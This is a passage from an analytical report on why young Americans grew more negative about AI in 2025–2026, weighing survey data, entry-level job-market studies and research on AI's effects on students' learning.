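Pessimism about the job market does not always extend to a person's own job. In two other surveys, young people worried less about their own jobs than the next older group did. In Annenberg's first wave, 29% of young adults worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Among those who were working, the figures were 33% and 48%. In Quinnipiac's survey, 26% of Gen Z workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 34% of millennial workers.

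### What young people say they feel

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a separate online survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted from 24 February to 4 March 2026. Gallup carried it out for the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. The respondents included 877 adult members of the Gallup Panel. Gallup reached the other 695, aged 14 to 18, through parents who belong to the Panel.

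Respondents said how much they agreed that AI made them feel various emotions. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. The share who felt anxious held steady, at 42% in 2026. The most common feeling that year was curiosity, at 49%.

Gallup gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for the whole sample. If the 2025 margin was similar, a change of more than about 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and the changes in excitement, hope and anger are all larger than that.

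Young people thus became less enthusiastic and angrier about AI, but not more anxious. Pew's surveys also show a loss of enthusiasm, with the share of young adults who felt more excited than concerned falling from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. An explanation of the youth gap based on fear, such as fear of unemployment, has to account for why anxiety did not rise.

The study adds less independent support than its size suggests. Its adult respondents come from the same Panel as those in the Bentley-Gallup survey, so the two samples may share members and any bias in who stays on the Panel. It also cannot measure a gap between younger and older people, because it includes no one over 29. The study does show that much of the change had happened by early March, two months before the Bentley-Gallup interviews. It found greater worry about AI at work, less faith that AI speeds up learning, and less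 excitement, even among daily users.

Its published margins also help in judging the 11-point rise on the harm question. The margin of error for the 916 respondents who had left school was 4.6 points, which implies a design effect of about 2. The earlier estimate for young adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey assumed 2.5. With a design effect of 2 and 400 young respondents a year, the margin for the rise falls from nearly 11 points to just under 10. The rise would then be slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

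### Whether the gap lasted

Annenberg's second survey wave, which ended on 19 July, still found the youth gap on broad questions. There is less evidence from the autumn.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 and over, but gives no percentages by age.

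In May, a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* found the opposite pattern on a similar question, with 64% of people under 30 saying AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

A difference between pollsters is a more plausible explanation for these results than young people growing more alarmed over the summer. In December 2025, a Fox News poll had already found voters under 30 more likely than those aged 65 and over to favor slower AI development. If all these results reflected real changes of opinion, the age groups would have had to swap places twice in less than a year. The fact that YouGov also conducted the CBS poll in which young people seemed relatively relaxed about jobs also supports this explanation.

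The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life barely changed between spring and autumn. It was 55% in March and 53% in the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opinion among the young and the old could still have moved in opposite directions, leaving the national figure steady. The AP-NORC poll is therefore the main sign that young adults were still warier in the autumn, but it covers only the speed of AI development and compares young adults only with the oldest Americans.

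### Young people in other countries

Young people outside the United States seem to be both more nervous and more excited about AI than older people, and do not appear to be more negative overall. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026. *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), Ipsos' New Zealand edition of the results, reports that on average 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited, both the highest of any age group.

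Since 52% and 56% add up to 108%, at least 8% of people under 35 must have felt both excited and nervous. The real overlap is probably larger, because Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that people are often both.

Pew asked people which feeling was stronger or whether the two were equal, so its results are hard to compare with the Ipsos figures. Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately, which allows a rough comparison. In March, 35% of Gen Z adults in the United States were very or somewhat excited about AI and 78% were very or somewhat concerned. The age ranges and wording differ, and people may be more willing to say they are "concerned" than "nervous". Even so, young Americans seem much less excited than the average for people under 35 in Ipsos's 32 countries.

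Part of that difference probably has little to do with youth. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An average over 32 countries could therefore hide a youth gap like the American one in some of the countries where people are more nervous.

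## The explanation from entry-level work

One common explanation for young adults' dislike of AI is that it threatens entry-level jobs. New office employees often do routine tasks, such as summarizing documents or fixing simple errors in code, while they learn the rest of the job. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, employers have less reason to hire beginners but still need experienced staff. AI would then hurt young people first, even if total employment did not fall.

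*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI might affect beginners most because of the kind of knowledge they have. New graduates mainly have codified knowledge, which can be taught from books. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. AI may be good at replacing codified knowledge while making people with tacit knowledge more productive.

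Employers may also respond to a new technology by hiring fewer people before they lay anyone off, as *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) points out. A hiring cut mostly hurts people who are still looking for a job, and the harm can last for years. People who start looking for work in a weak market tend to earn less and progress more slowly afterwards, according to *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026).

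In theory, AI could also help beginners by letting them do work that used to take years of experience. So the argument depends on what has happened to young workers and whether that has shaped young people's opinions of AI.

### Young people's views of AI at work

Marco Marabelli of Bentley University offers, as one explanation for young people's views, the fear that companies will use AI instead of people. Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, has a similar explanation for the rise in anger in Gallup's Gen Z study. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), he notes that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and suggests that people in mid-career can play around with AI without feeling as threatened by it. His "working theory", in Boston 25 News' *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (2026), is that some students have paid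 for four years of college and now see AI upending the industry they trained for.

This theory can explain why young people became angrier about AI between 2025 and 2026 but no more anxious. If they mainly feared unemployment, their anxiety would probably have risen too. Anger makes more sense if they feel that they did what was asked of them, at considerable expense, and that someone else then changed the rules.

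The contrast with mid-career workers has less support. The Gen Z study includes nobody over 29, and in the Annenberg and Quinnipiac surveys young people worried less about their own jobs than the next older group did. It is also unclear why people in their late twenties would be angrier than 21-year-olds if the problem is finding a first job. Perhaps more of the older ones have already had a bad experience looking for work.

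Gallup also asked employed Gen Z respondents to weigh the risks of AI in the workforce against its benefits. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 37% in 2025 to 48% in 2026, while the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 20% to 15%. The rest saw the two as about equal. If the margin of error for these workers was around 5 points in each year, chance alone would not normally produce an 11-point rise.

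The question was about risks in general, so some workers may have been thinking of problems other than lost jobs. In the same study, 69% said they would put more trust in work done without AI, compared with 28% for work done with its help. A worker who has to correct a colleague's AI-written report could see great risks in the technology without expecting it to replace anybody.

Students' choices of major are a better sign that career worries are serious. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026), published in April, 42% of bachelor's degree students said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major, as did 56% of associate degree students. Across both groups, 16% said they had already changed their field of study because of AI (21% of men and 12% of women). Students in technology and vocational programs were the most likely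 to reconsider, according to GZERO Media (2026).

Only 13% of bachelor's students had thought "a great deal" about a change, and thinking about one takes little effort. But students who did switch may have had to take extra courses or graduate later. Some of them may have moved toward AI rather than away from it. About one in seven students said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, slightly more than the 12% who cited concern about AI's effect on the job market.

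Gallup surveyed these 3,801 students in October 2025, between the last two Bentley-Gallup rounds. The students were 18 to 59 years old and came from an opt-in panel, so the results do not describe young adults exactly. Still, the results suggest that AI was affecting many students' career plans at least six months before 47% of young adults told Gallup that AI did more harm than good.

### The job market for recent graduates

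Job fears could explain young adults' opinions even if AI had taken no jobs, because people only need to believe that it has or soon will. Whether they are right still matters, because opinions that come from a real shortage of entry-level jobs will probably last as long as the shortage does, but those based on alarming headlines may fade when the headlines change.

The job market for new graduates has become harder. The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, tracks graduates aged 22 to 27. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), an article from the news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, 42.5% of employed graduates in this group had jobs that don't normally require a degree, the highest share since 2020. The New York Fed calls this underemployment, though such jobs are not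 always badly paid or unskilled.

The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause of recent graduates' relatively high unemployment. For decades, recent graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker. Olson (2026) points out in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that this advantage disappeared in early 2019, before the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT. Recent graduates' unemployment rate has since risen further above the average, and by June 2026 the gap was the largest on record.

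The changes in unemployment are also very small compared with the changes in opinion. Graduate unemployment rose from 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.7% in the fourth. Quartz (2026) reported that it was still 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, shortly before Gallup's interviews in May. That is an increase of about 0.4 percentage points, while the share of young adults who saw more harm than good in AI rose by 11 points between the two May surveys. Very few young adults can have changed their minds because they had just become unemployed.

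Many more people think they have seen AI take a job. *AI optimism fades among young adults* (Axios, 2026) reports that in a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Dozens of people can know the same laid-off worker, so this figure is compatible with few actual losses. Respondents also may not know why an employer let someone go.

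### Occupations most exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence for the entry-level argument comes from ADP, which handles payroll for other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford University, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which is how far current AI systems could do an occupation's tasks. They compared people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

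Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable shortfall among experienced workers.

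By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew over roughly the same months that young adults became more negative about AI.

The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not from young workers leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. This is to be expected if the entry-level argument is right, and it means that a count of layoffs would miss many of the people affected.

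Another result links the losses more closely to AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes estimates of how often people use Claude to automate a task and how often they use it to help them do the task themselves. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in the occupations with the most automation, with no similar decline in occupations where people mainly used AI for help. The link between automation and lost employment was strongest for the youngest workers and weakened steadily with age.

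Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was only about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. An aspiring software developer may therefore have had a much harder year than someone training as a nurse.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reached a similar result in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found that employment fell somewhat more in AI-exposed occupations, but only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

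### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Many are office jobs that require a degree and allow remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether these differences could explain the decline.

The table compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. It uses firms that ADP has observed since 2018. The margins of error come from the standard errors in the paper.

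| Factor taken into account | Employment growth compared with the least exposed occupations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three together | −8 points | ±11 |

Taking interest rates into account makes almost no difference, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Rates were a plausible explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand.

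Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The results barely change when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and the decline is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

Over-hiring across exposed occupations is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment grew by about 13 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but it then fell by about 30 points relative to them. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took employment below its earlier relative level. If the decline were only a correction, it should have stopped around the end of 2022.

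Of the three factors, education makes the most difference. Adjusting for the share of workers in an occupation who have degrees cuts the estimated decline in half, and after adjusting for all three factors, the decline could be zero. AI may do the most damage in jobs that rely on what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. The payroll records are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

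ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the youngest workers grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones at ADP firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference was only 2 points and could have been due to chance. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly for education, health care and public administration. Some young people who would once have joined a large company may be finding similar work at employers outside the ADP sample.

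Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the same research, that they cannot yet tell how much of the decline AI caused.

### Remote work and the hiring slowdown

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais think remote work has hurt young graduates more than AI has. New employees learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them, and managers find it harder to train people from a distance. An employer whose staff work from home may therefore prefer to hire people who already know the job.

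The three economists used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment in jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, and jobs that they can't, such as mechanical engineering. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment in the remote-capable jobs rose by almost a percentage point among young graduates and fell slightly among older workers. In the other jobs, the unemployment gap between young and old workers widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains 64% of the overall rise in young graduates' unemployment, though they describe the calculation as rough.

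Records from one large company support their account of why this happens. Employees there received more feedback when they worked next to their teammates, and the youngest lost the most when they didn't. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers, except on teams whose members worked in different places.

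Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. A London School of Economics study found that remote work had a clearer effect than AI on early-career hiring in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, according to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations began to fall behind those for senior jobs in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and that differences in remote work accounted for the gap.

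These results conflict with the payroll study, in which remote work explains only about 3 of the 18 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied the London researchers' method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI exposure. They think the results differ because the London study uses online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

Remote work probably explains the early part of the decline better than the recent part. When firms cut hiring, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds they employ falls gradually, as the oldest turn 26 and fewer new hires replace them. After about four years the whole age group has turned over and the number should level off. Remote work spread in 2020, so most of its effect should have appeared by 2024 or 2025, but the shortfall at ADP firms kept growing until at least June 2026. This doesn't rule out remote work, because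 employers may have been slow to notice how difficult remote training is. Emma Harrington, one of the three economists, told Michigan Public that AI's role could change over the next few years.

A simpler explanation is that employers of all kinds are hiring less. Workers are keeping their jobs, which leaves few openings for newcomers. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank, found this in industries across the economy. EPI's *Class of 2026* series reports that the information sector, often thought to be especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. It adds that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees too, although they are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

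The general slowdown is a good explanation for why young people as a whole are struggling, but a weaker one for why young workers in exposed occupations are doing worse than other young workers. Exposed occupations rely more on people who enter the labor market after college, so a hiring slump could hurt young workers in those occupations more. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar difference among occupations in which few workers have degrees.

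### Firms that adopt AI

AI exposure measures what AI could do, whether or not an employer uses it. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't is a more direct test.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms to compare firms that adopted generative AI with those that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply compared with other firms, according to their abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The decline reached about 9% within six quarters while senior employment held steady, according to SocialTalent's *The Junior Job Is Not Gone*.

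The main weakness of this comparison is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that was already planning to rely on a smaller, more experienced staff might be more likely to adopt it. Remote work could also affect the comparison, because other research suggests that firms with remote staff were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

A Danish study found no comparable effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to government records. Adopting AI had no effect on workers' earnings or hours, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. This is strong evidence against large losses among people who already had jobs, at least in Denmark in the early years of the technology, but weaker evidence about beginners, because workers' earnings and hours reveal little about people who were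 not hired.

Businesses report few layoffs. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey of firms in its region, more than 60% of service firms used AI, up from 40% a year earlier. They still responded mainly by retraining staff, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the bank's research blog. Some had reduced hiring because of AI, while others had added workers to help them use it. In May, the same blog reported that ads for jobs exposed to AI had not fallen much more than job ads in general since ChatGPT came out.

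The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for disruption across the whole labor market. Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025) reports that its researchers, in their first study with the Brookings Institution, described AI's effects as "lightning strikes" rather than "house fires". They compare how quickly the mix of occupations is changing with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived. A later update found that the mix was changing slightly faster than it did with those technologies, but found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

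The Yale findings and the payroll study could both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, so even a large loss among those in exposed jobs would hardly change the total.

### The summer of 2026

The class of 2026 provided a more recent test. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined how the class fared in June, July and August.

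They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. If AI were making it harder to start a career after college, recent graduates should have fallen behind both groups.

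They did not fall significantly behind, and there was no jump in unemployment. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raised the rate by almost two points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

They could still have missed a modest effect. The national survey reaches a limited number of recent graduates each month, and a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a café counts as employed. In the New York Fed's figures for the third quarter, graduate unemployment fell to 5.2%, its lowest in more than a year, while underemployment edged up to 42.5%.

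Together, these studies show that hiring of young people has weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI. AI may plausibly have caused part of that decline, particularly the most recent part, but nobody has shown how much. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* emphasizes that young people looking for work face a difficult market even if AI isn't responsible.

### How far job fears explain young adults' opinions

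The entry-level argument fits the latest year of the Bentley-Gallup survey fairly well. Young adults became more negative about AI, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose 13 points. They had also heard a lot of bad news about jobs. The first version of the payroll study came out in August 2025, between the two rounds, and received wide coverage. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

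But a 13-point rise in the share expecting job losses is probably too small to explain most of the 11-point rise on the harm question. Gallup's 2024 figures for all adults allow a rough estimate. In that survey, 31% saw more harm than good in AI, and 88% of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs, so about 27% of all adults held both views. Since 75% of all adults expected job losses, about 36% of that group also saw more harm than good (27 divided by 75). The same arithmetic gives about 15% for everyone else.

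The difference between 36% and 15% is 21 points. Suppose 13% of young adults began to expect job losses in the latest year, and this made them 21 points more likely to answer "more harm". The "more harm" share would then rise by about 3 points (13% of 21), or roughly a quarter of the actual increase.

This estimate could be too high, because disliking AI for other reasons may lead people to expect job losses. It could also be too low, because someone who already expected job losses in 2025 may have become much more worried about them by 2026 without changing their answer to Gallup's question about jobs.

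This explanation is also hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that older adults are slightly more likely than young adults to expect job losses but see less harm in AI.

Defenders of the entry-level argument can reply that the same forecast matters more to someone starting out. The payroll study gives this some support, because it found that firms were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations rather than letting existing staff go. The Quinnipiac University Poll is also consistent with this, since Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about job opportunities.

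Young workers' relative calm about their own jobs does not refute the reply, because a 23-year-old in a temporary job may care little whether AI makes it obsolete but a great deal about the next one. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people expect AI to make it harder to find the job they want.

Still, if expecting job losses affected young adults' views of AI twice as strongly as it affects the public's, the 13-point rise in the share expecting them would account for only about half of the increase in "more harm" answers. It would account for all of the increase only if nearly everyone who began to expect job losses had also switched to "more harm".

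Job fears explain even less well how the youth gap first appeared, because the share of young adults who expected job losses fell slightly between 2023 and 2025. Hiring in occupations exposed to AI was already weakening, so some young adults may have had trouble finding work without expecting job losses nationwide. But most of the evidence suggests that worry about jobs added to a dislike of AI that young adults had already begun to form.

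## The explanation from classrooms and learning

Worry about jobs explains little of how the youth gap first appeared, so something else probably contributed by 2025. School and college are a plausible source. People aged 18 to 25 in May 2026 were between 14 and 22 when ChatGPT came out, so many of them first used AI as students. A student who has a chatbot write an essay or solve an equation skips the work that should have taught them to do it. Young people may fear that they are losing skills or never gaining them.

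Most older adults had finished their education before they encountered AI. A 50-year-old who asks a chatbot to draft a report already knows how to write one, but a 19-year-old may not. So the same tool could seem more harmful to the younger person.

Semafor linked the souring mood in the Bentley-Gallup survey to AI's spread in classrooms and businesses, but only by noting that the two happened together. Gallup's own article did not offer classrooms as a cause. Its only result on education is that 29% of adults think AI is better than people at helping students with homework or studying, up from 26% in 2023. This was the only task on Gallup's list for which that share rose. People who think AI is very good at homework can still worry about what students learn from it.

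### What young people expect AI to do to learning

In its Gen Z study, the online survey of 14- to 29-year-olds from early 2026, Gallup asked how likely it was that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning more difficult in the future. Overall, 80% said this was very likely (34%) or somewhat likely (46%). That total was 74% among school students and 83% among Gen Z adults, according to K-12 Dive (2026), an education news site.

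The 80% probably overstates the worry. The question describes AI built for speed, the kind most likely to get in the way of learning, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give. On a more neutral question, about whether AI would help or hurt people's ability to think carefully about information, 42% expected harm.

Young people have also become less confident in AI's benefits. The share who agreed AI could help them learn faster fell seven points in a year to 46%, and the share who agreed it could help them get work done faster fell ten points to 56%. Both drops are larger than chance would normally produce, but the share who expected AI to harm critical thinking did not change significantly.

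RAND, a research organization, found growing worry about critical thinking. Education Week (2026) reports that the share of middle school students concerned about AI harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December. Among high school students, it rose from 55% to 65%. In December, 70% of college students said AI use might be harming their critical thinking.

RAND asked about concern, while Gallup asked for a prediction and let people answer that AI would neither help nor hurt. People can be concerned about a harm without predicting it. RAND's largest increase was also among middle school students, who are too young for either of Gallup's surveys.

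Some of this worry may come from adults rather than from students' own experience. In the Gen Z study, 59% of school students had talked with their parents about AI, and 79% of those, or nearly half of all the school students, had discussed the risk of relying on it too much.

### AI in schools and colleges

Schools changed their approach to AI quickly between the 2025 and 2026 Gen Z surveys. The share of school students who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. Most of these rules permit some use. Among students whose school had a policy, 65% could use AI for schoolwork in 2026, up from 55%. Multiplying the figures for each year shows that the share of all students with a policy that allowed AI rose from about 28% to 48%. (Gallup included students who said it depended on the teacher or the assignment.)

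Students did not start using AI much more as a result. About half of Gen Z used it at least weekly in both years. Zach Hrynowski of Gallup pointed out in an interview for *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026) that schools and workplaces were adopting AI faster than young people were. Some students may resent having to learn a tool they did not ask for.

But Hrynowski also said that students become a little less anxious and angry, and a little more hopeful, when a trusted adult such as a teacher shows them a good way to use AI. If guidance has that effect, the spread of school rules should have made students' views less negative. The causation could also be reversed, because teachers may find it easier to guide students who already like AI. Neither explanation supports the idea that school policies made young people angrier.

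College students have received more contradictory messages. In October 2025, more than half of the students in Gallup's survey of higher education said their school discouraged or prohibited AI use. Meanwhile, several large universities, including Arizona State and California State, were making deals with OpenAI to give students access to its tools. K-12 Dive reported that more than 3,400 people signed a petition by California State faculty against renewing that system's $17 million contract. The petition argued that the college version of ChatGPT, which students there could use for free, gave inaccurate answers and harmed teaching and learning.

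The best-known school restrictions came too late to affect the survey. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month. Gallup had finished its interviews four months earlier. The restrictions also apply mainly to children too young to take part in the survey.

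### Whether students who use AI learn less

Much of the research on AI in education cannot show whether AI changes how much students learn. A student who uses a chatbot may differ from one who doesn't in ability, motivation or spare time. Some published summaries that combine many studies are very favorable to AI, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes a review that found serious flaws in them.

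Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University looked for stronger evidence in a collection of 1,686 papers and published the results in November as the Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Only 52 papers tested cause and effect well enough to meet their standard, and 42 of those examined AI tools for students. Most of the newer papers were about college students, and few followed participants for long.

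Walker and colleagues distinguish between using AI to explain material or guide practice and using it to produce the work. Explanation and guidance look better for learning, though neither use helps consistently. Students who have AI do the work can end up worse off when they later have to manage without it. According to Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD also found that gains made with AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once students lose access.

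A trial with 211 US undergraduates shows how AI can help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave each student up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students used it. Everyone then took a test without AI and another a week later.

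On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They had spent a little less time writing and a little more reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the task more.

The benefits seemed to depend on how students used the tool. Those who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later showed no advantage. This evidence is limited because only 9% of the AI users (about seven people) relied on it mainly to do the work. They also chose to use it that way, so they might have learned less in any case.

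The trial also gave both groups the same amount of time. In real life, students can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

They compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem in ALEKS requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT came out. The table shows the change over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

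| Level | Change in time on word problems, compared with graph problems | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

The drop was largest among the students most able to use AI without an adult watching. In a related set of college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when they took the test unsupervised. They are therefore unlikely to have simply become quicker at word problems.

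Rismanchian and colleagues then checked what students remembered. On supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% compared with graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from a 2% fall to a 44% fall, and the researchers could not see who had used AI. The evidence that students spend less time on word problems is much stronger than the evidence that they learn less.

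Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI's effect on learning directly in a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students had unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, this access improved their practice results by 48%, but their scores on a later exam without AI were 17% lower. Students who practiced with a version that gave hints from teachers and withheld the answers did better on the exam than those with unrestricted access.

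Withholding answers does not always help, however. In a trial with 199 US college students, included in Walker and colleagues' review, students who received the answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who had to work through hints first. The explanation may matter more than whether the student has to wait for the answer.

Young people's fear of losing skills is therefore reasonable when AI does the work for them, but much less reasonable when it tutors them. Many students seem to see the difference. When Contractor and Reyes asked participants how AI affects learning in general, most described one way it helps and one way it harms. But students in both groups expected AI to raise their own test scores.

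The studies also suggest that students don't dislike learning with AI while they are doing it. Walker and colleagues found that students often reported a better experience with AI, even when it didn't help them learn more. If AI in the classroom has turned young people against the technology, worry about its later effects is a more likely reason than unpleasant lessons.

### Cheating, false accusations and the value of a degree

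AI could also anger students by making education seem unfair. A student who spends a weekend on an essay may get a lower grade than a classmate who spends ten minutes writing one with a chatbot. This would fit the Gen Z study, in which anger rose but anxiety did not.

Hrynowski told Walsh that 41% of school students believed all or most of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to. Gallup asked about classmates because students may not admit to breaking the rules themselves, but guesses about other people can be badly wrong, especially when rumors spread easily.

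Students report less cheating when asked about themselves. Packback's *Generation AI* (2026), a January 2026 survey of nearly 700 college students, found rates of dishonesty similar to those from before AI. Only 5% said they frequently used AI to generate assignments, according to Briefly's *Students embrace AI but fear false accusations*. Packback sells teaching software to colleges, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Rismanchian and colleagues report that in other researchers' surveys, which used methods that make it easier to admit to cheating, between 20% and 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. These figures could include students who did it only once.

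Honest students worry instead that a teacher or detection software will wrongly accuse them. In Packback's survey, nearly three-quarters had moderate or major concern about this. In a YouGov survey in the United Kingdom, a similar share of student AI users felt stressed that their work would be wrongly flagged, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). These students might blame the college, the software or AI itself, but neither survey shows which.

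There is less evidence that students think AI has made their degrees worthless. The news site Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,047 college students in 2025, and relatively few said AI had diminished the value of college, according to beSpacific's *How AI Is Changing Not ‘Killing’ College*. This is a little surprising, since many students were reconsidering their majors because of AI around the same time, but they may doubt the value of a particular field and still value college.

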